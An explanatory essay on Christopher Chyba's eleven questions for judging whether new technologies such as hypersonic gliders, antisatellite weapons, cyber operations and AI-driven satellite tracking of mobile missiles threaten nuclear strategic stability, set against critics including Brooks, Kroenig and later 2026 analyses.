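# Christopher Chyba on AI, emerging technologies and nuclear stability

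## Who is Christopher Chyba, and what does he mean by strategic stability?

Christopher Chyba is an American planetary scientist and security scholar at Princeton University who studies how a nuclear war might begin and what arms control could do to prevent one. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), he set out eleven questions for judging whether a new technology makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and applied them to hypersonic weapons, antisatellite weapons and artificial intelligence. The essay appeared in a special issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Chyba and Robert Legvold, a political scientist at Columbia University, edited the special issue.

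Chyba took a doctorate in astronomy at Cornell in 1991. By 1993 he was working at the White House, first on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. He later worked in the national security division of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left in 1995 and went on to Stanford, where he taught geological sciences and co-directed the Center for International Security and Cooperation. The MacArthur Foundation gave him a fellowship in 2001 for his work in planetary science and international security, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Christopher F. Chyba*. After moving to Princeton, he ran its Program on Science and Global Security from 2006 to 2016.

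Chyba continued his scientific research alongside his government work. Princeton University's page *Christopher F. Chyba* lists research on the role of impacts from space in the origin of life, on the Tunguska explosion and on the ice shell of Jupiter's moon Europa. He sat on President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology from 2009 to 2017, where he co-chaired working groups on antibiotic resistance and biodefence. He served on the Biden transition's national security and foreign policy team, and from January 2023 to January 2025 he was back in the national security division of the White House science office. The *Dædalus* essays appeared three years before that last post and give his own views, not those of any administration.

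### Deterrence and the second strike

In their *Conclusion* (2020) to the *Dædalus* issue, Chyba and Legvold cite an open estimate that a US Trident submarine can put a 455-kiloton warhead, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, within a football field's length of a target over six thousand miles away. Launched from closer in, the warhead might arrive in six to ten minutes. They write that a single 750-kiloton warhead, a yield that some Russian missiles reportedly carry, would kill more than 1.8 million people almost at once and wound over 2 million if it exploded above Midtown Manhattan, not counting casualties from fires or fallout. Missile defences can stop only a small number of such warheads, and an attacker can add countermeasures more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

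Without a reliable defense against nuclear attack, the nuclear powers have depended on deterrence, the threat to retaliate so severely that nobody sees a gain in attacking. The threat works only if the weapons behind it can survive an attack. If one country could destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, called a first strike, its leaders might be tempted to try in a bad enough crisis. The rival's leaders, knowing this, would be tempted to fire before they lost the chance. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back, weakens both temptations, because the attacker can no longer escape retaliation and the defender can wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

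When both sides have such a force, the result is mutual assured destruction. In *The End of Arms Control?*, Linton Brooks (2020), a former US nuclear weapons official who wrote for the same *Dædalus* issue, calls it "a fact to be accepted and managed". Wolfsthal (2020), another contributor, argues that the US-Soviet arms treaties from 1972 onwards lasted because each government came to trust that it could keep a survivable force and that the other shared that aim.

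Chyba uses missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target, to show that the danger of a technology depends heavily on where a country deploys it. Russia's SS-19 reportedly carries six warheads. If such a missile is in a silo whose location is known, an attacker can hope to destroy all six with one or two of its own warheads. An attacker has no such advantage against the same kind of missile on a submarine that nobody can find, though Chyba concedes that the extra warheads at sea may still make an adversary more afraid of an overwhelming first strike.

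Even so, Chyba and Legvold see four ways deterrence could fail: a conventional war that one side believes it must escalate, a false alarm under time pressure, a misinformed leader, and an irrational one. Deterrence works on people who weigh the consequences with decent information, so it offers little protection in the last two cases. Chyba and Legvold think nuclear weapons probably helped keep the major powers from fighting one another after 1945, though they acknowledge that some scholars doubt it. They also see problems with abolition. Nobody yet knows how to verify that every hidden warhead is gone, and in a later crisis countries might race to rebuild their weapons and use them first.

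### Two kinds of stability

"Strategic stability" is the usual name for the condition in which these failures are unlikely. Chyba notes that the term has no single agreed definition and uses his own, which has two parts.

The first is crisis stability, which means that states do not escalate to nuclear use even in a crisis, which can include a conventional war already under way. Each state must recognise that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation, and therefore choose not to launch one. The situation must also withstand mistakes. Leaders might misread information or act on information that is false, whether planted or simply wrong, or command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders direct nuclear forces) might break down. Chyba considers only the first nuclear use, not how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun.

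The second part is arms race stability, which holds when rivals have incentives to avoid cycles of action and reaction in building weapons. Such cycles cost money, but Chyba worries more that they can end in deployments that make a first strike more attractive. A technology may help one part of stability and hurt another.

Brooks, writing in the same volume as Chyba, defines strategic stability differently, using three criteria. By "crisis stability" he means that nobody has an incentive to be the first to use military force of any type, and by "first strike stability" that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Once a conventional war has broken out, crisis stability has therefore failed in Brooks's sense but may still hold in Chyba's. Chyba's definition also covers mistakes, while Brooks's three criteria concern only incentives. This difference matters because much of Chyba's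 worry about AI is about mistakes.

Chyba sets aside a still broader definition, in which strategic stability describes a security environment where states feel no temptation to go to war, with or without nuclear weapons. Brooks writes that the Russian government uses the term so broadly that it sometimes seems a synonym for national security policy. American usage can also be broad. Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, a State Department paper, proposed to preserve stability through nuclear arms control, norms of behaviour in cyberspace and outer space, and coordinated policy on technology competition. Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, complained that the term had no agreed contemporary meaning even inside the United States.

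Chyba's narrower definition of strategic stability leaves out the political quarrels that bring states close to war, and Brooks thinks those quarrels decide whether anyone deliberately starts one. But it gives analysts a test they can apply to a particular weapon in the hands of a particular country. Chyba calls a technology "new" if no military has yet overtly deployed it on a significant scale, so its effects on stability are still mostly to come. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) still relied on that definition of "new" six years later.

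By contrast, he uses a broad definition of arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who founded the modern theory of the subject in 1961, counted as arms control "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. This definition includes data exchanges and crisis hotlines as well as ratified treaties. Brooks regrets that the term has since come to mean only treaties and wants to restore the older sense, but he questions whether anyone knows how to limit a war, as Schelling and Halperin hoped, after the first nuclear weapon has gone off.

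Another objection comes from James Cameron, the volume's historian of arms control, who argues that the superpowers used arms control to preserve their dominance at the expense of their allies' military options. They valued the 1963 test ban treaty partly because it would help keep Germany from getting a bomb. Chyba and Legvold accept the point and conclude that leaders will return to nuclear arms control only if it also serves their larger political aims.

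### The American Academy project

These definitions come from a collective project that Chyba and Legvold chaired. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences explains in *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* that the project, which has the same title, set out to find a new framework for relations among the nine nuclear-armed states. It started from the premise that the principles behind the Cold War nuclear order had badly eroded and that nuclear use in the near future had become more likely. The project brought together experts and policymakers in Chicago, New York, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Washington, and its contributors consulted officials at the State and Defense Departments about their main concerns.

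*Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, a project paper by Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov, lists the working group's 23 members. They included James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who works on the escalation risks of cyberwarfare; Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who tracks the world's warheads; Scott Sagan of Stanford, who has written on nuclear accidents; and the former officials Brooks and Steven Pifer. All 23 worked at American institutions, but foreign experts contributed to the publications. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert, co-wrote that paper, and Li Bin, a Chinese nuclear policy expert, wrote for *Dædalus*.

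The Spring 2020 issue has fourteen essays, including the editors' introduction and conclusion. Its authors met once to plan and again to criticise one another's drafts. In their *Introduction* (2020), Legvold and Chyba recommend the exercise to the nuclear powers themselves. The issue concentrates on the United States, Russia and China, which the editors describe as a practical place to begin. Legvold and Chyba's *Meeting the Challenges of a New Nuclear Age* (2020) includes warhead estimates for 2019 that show China with far fewer than the other two, at about 6,500 for Russia, 6,185 for the United States and 290 for China. Sagan and Vipin Narang led a later phase of the project on countries with small nuclear forces.

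### Three trends that feed one another

Three worries prompted the volume. Nuclear relationships had grown more complex, involving more states with greater capabilities. Treaty-based arms control between the United States and Russia had nearly collapsed. And new technologies seemed likely, together, to be destabilising. Chyba and Legvold argue that these trends "may reinforce one another in powerful ways", and they draw most of their evidence from the volume's lead essay.

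In *A Nuclear World Transformed*, Miller (2020) uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as his main example of how a third rival can undermine a treaty between two. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987. It banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within four years the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, according to The Strategist's *Towards a multilateral arrangement for controlling nuclear weapons* (2018). China was never a party. It invested heavily in shore-based missiles that threatened US ships and allies in the western Pacific, and about 95 percent of its missiles fell within the range banned for the United States and Russia, according to The Japan Times (2020). Many in Washington came to see the treaty as a handicap. Russia had a similar grievance, because Chinese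 missiles could reach its territory and it could not deploy an equivalent.

The US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. At the same time, news broke of a planned American missile "intended to counter China", and the defense secretary said he wanted ground-based missiles in Asia as soon as possible.

Miller does not claim that China alone ended the treaty. He treats the American and Russian accusations of cheating against each other as the proximate cause, and a later report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024) states simply that the United States withdrew after Russia violated the treaty. The events of August 2019 are good evidence that China weighed on the American decision, but they don't show whether the United States would have abandoned a treaty that Russia was keeping. The structural complaint is not just an American one. In *Five Years without the INF Treaty*,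 Chekov (2024), writing from Moscow, also counts the treaty's bilateral nature among its controversial features. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic warheads, lapsed in February 2026, and in *The Return of Nuclear Competition*, Bommakanti links the Trump administration's decision to let it lapse to competition with China.

Missile defence connects all three trends. The United States built its national system to defend against North Korea and, prospectively, Iran. In 2020 it had 44 interceptors, with plans for 64, while New START limited Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Brooks reports that many Russian experts accept that the system cannot stop their missiles today but fear that it will improve. Russia therefore demanded binding limits on the European part of American missile defences before it would discuss a new treaty. Brooks thought no plausible US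 Senate would ratify such limits, and he judged missile defence the most serious obstacle to agreement between the two countries.

The effects may spread further. China objected when the United States placed a missile defence radar in South Korea, arguing that it could collect data on Chinese warheads. If China enlarges its forces in response, Miller expects India to react, and then Pakistan. This was a forecast in 2020, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the INF case.

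Losing treaties makes the technology more frightening in turn. New START gave each side information about the other's forces, and Brooks warned that neither could get some of it any other way. Chyba argues that without such transparency, a government that cannot see its rival's progress in cyber weapons or military AI is more likely to assume the worst, and may then adopt a posture that makes nuclear use easier.

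### How the three powers see one another

The volume's American, Russian and Chinese perspectives barely overlap. Brad Roberts, who wrote the American essay, sees Russia as a dangerous adversary that has built its nuclear posture to serve an aggressive foreign policy. He worries most that US deterrence will fall short. He therefore opposes taking US and Russian missiles off high alert, a precaution many people favour, because he thinks it would increase the danger.

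Fink and Oliker (2020), in *Russia's Nuclear Weapons in a Multipolar World*, describe the same rivalry from Russia's side. Russian leaders see nuclear weapons as guarantors of their country's sovereignty and great-power status. They see the United States improving its missile defences and appearing to reject mutual vulnerability, the condition on which Cold War stability rested. On this view, Russia's modernised arsenal exists to deter an American attack, and each government describes its own programme as a response to the other's.

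Li (2020), in *The Revival of Nuclear Competition in an Altered Geopolitical Context*, worries that big powers preoccupied with "power competition" will use the influence of nuclear weapons to defend their position, making confrontation more dangerous. As Legvold and Chyba summarise his essay, China neither hopes nor intends to match the United States or Russia, and is struggling to build a deterrent it can trust. Li also says that the numerical limits in US-Russian treaties "cannot apply to China", whose arsenal was then less than a twentieth the size of either country's.

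That picture of China was out of date by 2024, when the country had begun a large-scale nuclear buildup. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) found that international experts disagreed about why. Some saw the buildup as a response to US missile defences and precision conventional weapons, which would make it an example of the action-reaction cycle in Chyba's definition. Others saw a revisionist agenda and a shift towards a much more aggressive nuclear strategy.

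## How does Chyba judge whether a new technology makes nuclear war more likely?

Chyba asks eleven questions about how a technology spreads, what it does to deterrence and how it would affect leaders in a crisis. He wanted governments to make this kind of assessment whenever they considered a new technology that might affect stability, and he invited others to change or add to the questions.

Chyba limits his analysis to the major nuclear powers and to technologies that militaries could deploy on a significant scale within about twenty years. Of the technologies he lists, the time limit probably excludes only the detection of submarines by the antineutrinos from their reactors. The limit to major powers excludes laser enrichment of uranium, which could help new countries get the bomb but would hardly change the largest arsenals. He counts cyber weapons as new, even though states already use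 them, because nobody has yet seen their greatest potential effect in war.

The answers depend on deployment as much as on the technology, as with multiple-warhead missiles in silos and on submarines. Chyba's older example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy introduced in 1917 but long treated as a scout for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power and used them that way. An assessment therefore has to specify which country owns the weapon, how it would use it and against whom.

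### The eleven questions

Four questions concern how fast a technology develops and spreads:

1. Is it a weapon system or an enabling technology? A hypersonic glide vehicle is a weapon. AI is an enabling technology, which makes arms control much less practical.
2. Will it spread quickly to the other major nuclear powers? Cost, complexity, commercial uses and the need for hands-on know-how all matter. Biotechnology is getting cheaper so fast that its spread seems inevitable to Chyba. Rapid spread may also reduce the advantage of getting a technology first.
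3. Can a country make important advances without its rivals noticing? Missile defence needs tests that rivals can watch, but cyber weapons may stay hidden until someone uses them, or even afterwards.
4. Does the technology advance faster than governments can negotiate rules for it?

Another four concern deterrence and defence:

5. Could an attack do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response? In 2010 the Obama administration cited biological weapons as one reason not to declare that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack.
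6. Could the victim tell who attacked? Missiles have a launch point that trackers can probably identify. Lasers may be harder to trace, and some biological and cyber attacks harder still. Attackers who expect to stay hidden are harder to deter, and if they turn out to be wrong, the victim may answer with nuclear weapons.
7. Could a rival mistake its use for preparation for a first strike?
8. Is there a credible defence against it, and would that defence be stabilising? Better disease surveillance blunts a biological attack and threatens nobody. Missile defence is a harder case.

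The last three concern decisions in a crisis:

9. Does it improve a first strike so much that a rival would be more likely to fire first, or to retaliate with less thought? Chyba's historical example is the pairing of multiple warheads with enough accuracy to destroy even very hardened targets.
10. Does it change how much time leaders have, or how well they can see what is happening? Some technologies might help. The weapons expert Lora Saalman suggests that China is pursuing quantum encryption partly to stop anyone feeding false data into its communications during an attack.
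11. Would the deployment meet the conditions for a normal accident?

The term "normal accident" comes from a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious failures are to be expected in a system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipated. Tight coupling means that these interactions often happen too fast for people to step in. The usual ways of making such a system more reliable may not help, and can make matters worse.

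Trinkunas and Lin retell a near miss that Scott Sagan described in *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alert at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, signalling the start of a war. An officer there recognised the mistake before any nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The links between the bases were complex enough for a bear to trigger a war alarm, but slow enough for one person to intervene in time. Chyba's eleventh question is about technologies that would remove the time to intervene.

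### Do hypersonic weapons cut warning time?

Many of Chyba's answers about hypersonic glide vehicles are reassuring. Rivals can watch the tests, so they will have a fair idea of one another's progress, and development is slow enough for governments to negotiate limits. But he worries about what American gliders might do to China's second-strike force. Joshua Pollack, editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, wrote in 2015 that the perception of shorter decision times was encouraging the Chinese military to change its nuclear posture. The military was discussing a higher state of alert and continual submarine patrols.

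Chyba then asks whether the perception is correct. Li Bin has calculated that a warhead launched from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in about fourteen minutes. Ballistic missile warheads are already hypersonic, re-entering the atmosphere at up to 24 times the speed of sound. Chyba wants military analysts to work out in which scenarios, if any, a glider would arrive sooner.

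Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, did this for intercontinental ranges by computing flight times for a glider and a ballistic missile with the same booster. The glider was slightly faster than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc, but slower than one on a flatter path. This is because air resistance slows the glider. A vehicle that begins its glide at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres.

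They did not model a 4,000-kilometre shot, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Their glider starts gliding 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at 6.1 kilometres per second. The remaining 900 kilometres would take at least another two and a half minutes, for a total close to Li's fourteen, so Chyba's doubt about speed looks well founded.

He also considers whether some other property of gliders is the real problem, and cites Dean Wilkening, a defence analyst at Johns Hopkins University. Wilkening argues that gliders manoeuvre so well that the defender cannot discern the target until the last few minutes. In a war with the United States, China's leaders might see a glider heading for their conventional missiles, fear it was aimed at their nuclear ones and launch those while the glider was still in the air. Wilkening's briefing *Hypersonic Weapon and Strategic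 Stability* (2020) illustrates this with a map of the area around Beijing, which shows the DF-21, which he classes as a conventional missile, and the DF-31, a strategic nuclear one, and marks distances of only 200 and 250 kilometres. He adds that the defender creates this ambiguity by mixing the two kinds of force, but that manoeuvring makes the attack harder to interpret.

Better sensors would only partly solve the problem. Tracy and Wright found that a glider gets so hot that American early-warning satellites could detect it for most of its flight. But after it had slowed and cooled too much for even the newest satellites in their analysis to detect, it could reach any point in an area about the size of Pennsylvania, large enough to contain both sites in Wilkening's example. Ground radar would detect the glider only in the last few hundred kilometres of its flight. China, the country in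 Chyba's case, was still developing its own early-warning satellites at the time.

By Chyba's definition, hypersonic missiles are no longer new. Kroenig (2021) wrote in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* that Russia and China had already deployed them. Russia has used them in Ukraine since March 2022. The United States "is building" offensive systems, according to the notice for the Heritage Foundation's September event *The Hypersonic Landscape* (2026).

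The Russian missiles have performed worse than many people predicted. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told the Senate that there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. Three years later Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched Russian missile. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) states that Ukraine has since reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept Kinzhals. The Kinzhal is a modified short-range ballistic missile with a range of around 500 kilometres, and some analysts doubt that it manoeuvres enough to count as hypersonic. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how intercontinental gliders would perform. It is better evidence about forecasts, because officials who had called such weapons revolutionary were soon describing the Kinzhal as one more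 missile.

### Satellites, spying and early warning

Antisatellite weapons raise the danger of misreading more directly. In 2018 US intelligence expected Russian and Chinese antisatellite weapons to reach initial operational capacity within several years. Chyba borrows a scenario from James Acton in which China, during a war in East Asia, destroys some of the American satellites that detect missile launches so that its conventional missiles can get past American defences. Because those satellites warn of both conventional and nuclear attacks, leaders in Washington could take this for an attempt to blind them before a nuclear strike.

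A 2015 Pentagon paper listed ways to keep satellite services going under attack, including the rapid launch of replacements. Chyba also asks whether each measure would calm a crisis as well as help to win a war. A nuclear missile takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who fear that one is coming will not be reassured by the promise of new satellites some hours later. Chyba therefore prefers measures that let the system survive an attack, such as spreading the sensors over more satellites, protecting them and using deception.

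Spreading the sensors out may bring its own risks. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the shape of a network affects which kind of nuclear escalation it makes more likely. When conventional and nuclear functions share a few large hubs, an attack on a hub in a conventional war can easily damage nuclear command, so the main danger is inadvertent escalation. When they share many small nodes, any single attack matters less, but the network is more complex, and Schneider expects the greater danger to be accidental nuclear use. The most resilient design in her scheme keeps the two functions apart and uses many small nodes, but it is also the most expensive and the least efficient. Her scheme is a set of hypotheses, but it suggests that a defence (the subject of Chyba's eighth question) can make accidents (the subject of his eleventh) more likely.

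Cyber intrusion creates a similar problem without any visible attack. Chyba argues that a government that finds foreign code in the network carrying its nuclear orders may not be able to tell whether the intruder is collecting intelligence, preparing to weaken conventional forces or trying to disable nuclear command before a first strike.

Evidence from actual cyber operations so far points to less escalation than this reasoning would suggest. Schneider reviews studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, cyber operations in conventional wars, war games and survey experiments. The studies found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seemed to stabilise a crisis. These findings should lower the estimate of how often intrusions lead to escalation in general, but they are weaker evidence about Chyba's case, in which a nuclear power discovers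 an intruder in its command system during a war, because researchers have had to study that case mostly through games. One such study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), drew attention to confidence and perhaps misplaced certainty as well as fear. Chyba's questions address the fear of the side under attack more than overconfidence in the side with the cyber weapon.

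### One missile defence, two adversaries

Missile defence shows most clearly why Chyba wants a separate assessment for each adversary. The American ground-based system is not new, but he uses it to illustrate his question about defences. North Korea has few long-range missiles, so a system that could stop them might deter its leaders from firing. China's leaders have to consider that an American first strike could destroy most of their intercontinental missiles, leaving only a few for the interceptors to stop. The same system may therefore be stabilising against North Korea but destabilising against China.

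American policy has since moved towards the case that worried Chyba. In its 2019 Missile Defense Review, the Pentagon already said that policy must address advanced Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of North Korea and Iran. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, since named Golden Dome, to defend against peer adversaries too. Tracy reports that the head of the US Missile Defense Agency has told Congress that the United States can already intercept hypersonic missiles in the last phase of flight. Even if the larger shield never works, American officials can no longer easily tell Beijing that their defences are meant only for North Korea.

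### No weights and no overall score

Chyba gives no rule for weighing reassuring answers against alarming ones. Glide vehicles, for example, do well on visibility and on the prospects for negotiation, but badly on the risk that a rival will misread an attack.

Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, an overview of a special issue of the *Texas National Security Review*, concludes that the effects of new technologies may vary by technology, over time, between countries and between leaders. A single score for "hypersonic weapons" would hide these differences, which Chyba wants analysts to find.

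But without weights, two analysts can agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to build the weapon. This seems to have happened with hypersonic missiles. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) interviewed experts and reviewed the literature, and found that the experts' positions depended on what they wanted to achieve against Russia and China rather than on their technical assessments. Chyba acknowledges that some supporters of a new technology may prefer an advantage to stability.

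A stricter test exists for at least one of Chyba's questions, the ninth. In his briefing, Wilkening says that the nuclear balance becomes truly unstable in a crisis only if each side can significantly improve its chance of survival by striking first, and only by striking first. Checking this requires calculations based on the number of warheads, their accuracy and the survival of forces on both sides. With a threshold like that, analysts could separate weapons that really make a first strike attractive from weapons that merely look threatening. It would not cover false alarms or misread attacks, which are a large part of Chyba's concern.

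The answers are also forecasts, and such forecasts have a poor record. Tracy studied four Russian weapons that debuted in Ukraine and found that each performed better or worse than expected. That is a reason to ask the eleven questions again once a weapon is in use.

### Does it matter who has the technology?

Kroenig, a professor of government at Georgetown University, thinks most of this literature takes the wrong approach. He does not name Chyba, but he objects to studies that treat states as interchangeable "black boxes" and ask only what a weapon would tempt them to do. He argues that states use technology to pursue aims they already have. Because the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, he thinks new technology in their hands will tend to reinforce stability. Russia and China, in his view, want to revise that order. He sees the greatest danger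 as new technology making one of them confident enough to attack a neighbour, which could bring in the United States and lead to nuclear escalation. He therefore wants the democracies to keep their technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China.

Kroenig also disputes the idea behind many of the fears, that leaders must use their weapons or lose them. He argues that this is a false dilemma because leaders in a crisis have other options, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most destructive choice. He adds that historically, parity between rivals has gone together with conflict and uneven power with peace, so clear American superiority might be safer than balance.

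Kroenig is more convincing than Chyba on how wars begin. None of Chyba's questions is about which government is likely to attack its neighbours, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came within months of Kroenig's article. However, the complaint about black boxes does not apply to Chyba, who insists on considering particular countries and deployments.

Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine that the United States would use a new advantage to attack Russia or China. Chyba's reasoning suggests a reply. He writes that stability depends on perception as well as objective reality, and Chinese planners cannot base their country's survival on a belief that American intentions are good and will stay good. If they see gliders and interceptors that could together remove their deterrent, they may put their missiles on higher alert, whatever Washington intends. Kroenig's argument also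 doesn't address the danger once a war is under way, and the United States need not have started that war. In Wilkening's scenario, American forces are trying to destroy conventional targets, and they might be doing so to defend an ally that China had attacked.

His point about false dilemmas is stronger. It gives a reason to doubt that leaders would deliberately launch first out of fear, but it works less well against mistakes, because leaders who wrongly believe that a nuclear attack has begun think they are retaliating. The unsettled dispute over why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal is also relevant. It would support Chyba if China is responding to American weapons, and Kroenig if China plans to revise the regional order.

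### The view from 2026

The *Texas National Security Review* roundtable that Greitens introduces is closer to Chyba's view than to Kroenig's. Its organisers, Trinkunas and Lin, cite Kroenig as a sceptic and describe their contributors as collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term. They share Chyba's worries about first strikes, misread attacks and leaders having less time to decide. They also consider the spread of these technologies to more states, while Chyba considers only the major powers. They pay much more attention than he does to psychology, noting that people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts and that overconfident leaders misjudge what their weapons can do. Chyba's tenth question covers how much time and information leaders have, but not how well they would use them.

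The organisers describe another path to instability. An attacker who can damage nuclear forces with conventional or cyber weapons may expect the victim to hesitate before retaliating with nuclear weapons, which makes the attack more tempting.

They also set out the opposite case, that accurate long-range conventional weapons give leaders a way to respond without using nuclear weapons. In Ukraine, hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and long-range drones have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation, although the Biden administration seriously feared in autumn 2022 that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single war, and only one of the two armies fighting had nuclear weapons.

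One of their suggestions would make several of Chyba's questions less pressing. The United States plans for launch on warning because its silo-based missiles might not survive a first strike. If it gave up those missiles and relied on submarines and aircraft, it could wait until nuclear weapons had verifiably exploded before retaliating. A president would then face much less pressure to decide at once if a glider arrived a few minutes early or a warning satellite went dark.

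## Could AI expose hidden nuclear forces or distort nuclear decisions?

The United States could wait before retaliating because its submarines are so hard to find. Russia and China also hide nuclear missiles on land by putting them on trucks. In his 2020 essay, Chyba's main example of how AI might endanger stability is a surveillance system that could find those trucks.

Chyba picked a single application because he expected AI's effects on stability to vary widely from one use to another. The technology was moving fast, its development in the United States was mostly commercial, and it was already too widespread for any inspection scheme he could imagine. He wrote that the pace had led some observers to ask whether civilisation could prevent an AI takeover. This is the essay's only mention of a takeover, and he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Henry Kissinger for the question without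 answering it.

### How satellites might find a missile truck

The argument starts with the accuracy of modern warheads, which leaves even hardened silos exposed to a first strike. A missile on a truck isn't hardened, but it can survive as long as the attacker doesn't know where it is.

Satellites might remove that uncertainty if enough of them watched an entire road network day and night, even through cloud. Human analysts could not review so many images in time, so AI would have to find the launchers and track them from image to image. Chyba thought such a system would become credible against North Korea first. Russia and China are so large that near-continuous coverage would take a very large number of satellites.

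How well satellites can track a mobile launcher depends heavily on how often they image it. Chyba gives no figures for this, but a rough calculation can assume that a launcher averages 40 kilometres an hour. If it is imaged once an hour, it can be up to 40 kilometres away by the next image, anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. Imaging it every minute cuts that distance to about 670 metres and the circle to about 1.4 square kilometres. The launcher has to use roads, which would narrow the search in both cases.

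The weapon's flight time matters too. Li Bin calculated that a warhead from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would take fourteen minutes to arrive, and the same launcher could drive more than 9 kilometres in that time. In Chyba and Legvold's example of Midtown Manhattan, a 750-kiloton explosion makes houses collapse out to 5.7 kilometres. If a launcher is about as fragile as a house, even a perfect image at the moment of firing would not guarantee its destruction. The attacker would have to fire from closer in, use several warheads or send the weapon new coordinates in flight. Chyba thought that hypersonic weapons, combined with the satellites, might hit a launcher before the attacker lost track of it. Gliders have little or no speed advantage over ballistic missiles, but their ability to manoeuvre could help if they could receive updates in flight.

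In 2019 the satellites for this did not exist, though companies were building constellations of the right size. About 2,100 active satellites were in orbit that August. SpaceX had begun launching satellites for its Starlink internet network and hoped to have more than 2,000 in orbit by the mid-2020s. It planned to launch 12,000, and perhaps eventually 42,000. By 2025 Starlink alone had several thousand satellites in orbit, far more than the world total in 2019.

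Chyba cited Starlink only to show how large a satellite constellation can be, since its satellites do not photograph the ground. Two other companies came closer to what tracking would need. Planet Labs had more than three hundred miniature satellites, which photographed all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of three to five metres. Capella Space was launching radar satellites, which work in any weather, and promised hourly images of every point on Earth in sub-metre detail. A daily image is nearly useless for tracking a truck that can drive all day, and an hourly one still leaves the circle of 5,000 square kilometres to search. Chyba acknowledged that none of these constellations could monitor mobile missiles or was meant to. He claimed only that tracking them by satellite might not be incredible within twenty years, or by about 2040.

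### Are mobile missiles becoming findable?

Chyba drew on an older dispute. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States was approaching nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm its rivals in a first strike. In 2017 they argued more broadly that better accuracy was defeating hardened shelters and better sensors were defeating concealment. The Russian analysts Pavel Podvig and Alexei Arbatov were among those who answered the earlier work, and Benoît Pelopidas answered the 2017 article.

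Chyba's own essay gives some of the best reasons for doubt, citing a 2007 study by Li Bin on tracking Chinese missiles. A country can hide its launchers in tunnels or use the terrain, fill the roads with decoys, and jam or hack the satellites. Trinkunas and Lin add that it can also attack the AI by corrupting its training data or feeding it false images. As a small-scale example, they cite the 2019 Hong Kong protests, where demonstrators used handheld lasers against surveillance cameras and wore masks to defeat facial recognition. Missile crews might only need to fool the system often enough to make an attacker doubt that a first strike was worth the risk. Trinkunas and Lin conclude only that AI surveillance, combined with stealthy autonomous weapons and very fast munitions, could put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk".

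Finding the launchers is also only part of a disarming strike. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so tracking matters only once the launchers have been alerted. Even a well-executed strike would probably miss some submarines or trucks, and the attacker would need missile defences that could stop whatever survived. Current defences are far from capable of that, though pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheap enough to build in the thousands.

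Others see the danger as more immediate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence that depends on forces surviving an attack. That would be less likely if AI spread quickly among the major powers, as Chyba's second question suggests it might, but an attacker would need only a brief lead.

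Two attacks in 2025 offer some evidence from real wars. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers and Israel's campaign against Iran, which combined intelligence, unconventional operations and conventional forces to weaken Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. It concludes that mobile nuclear forces now have to withstand a rapidly changing threat. It adds that China's forces are more vulnerable to a disarming strike than a comparison of numbers suggests, because China has concentrated on building silos.

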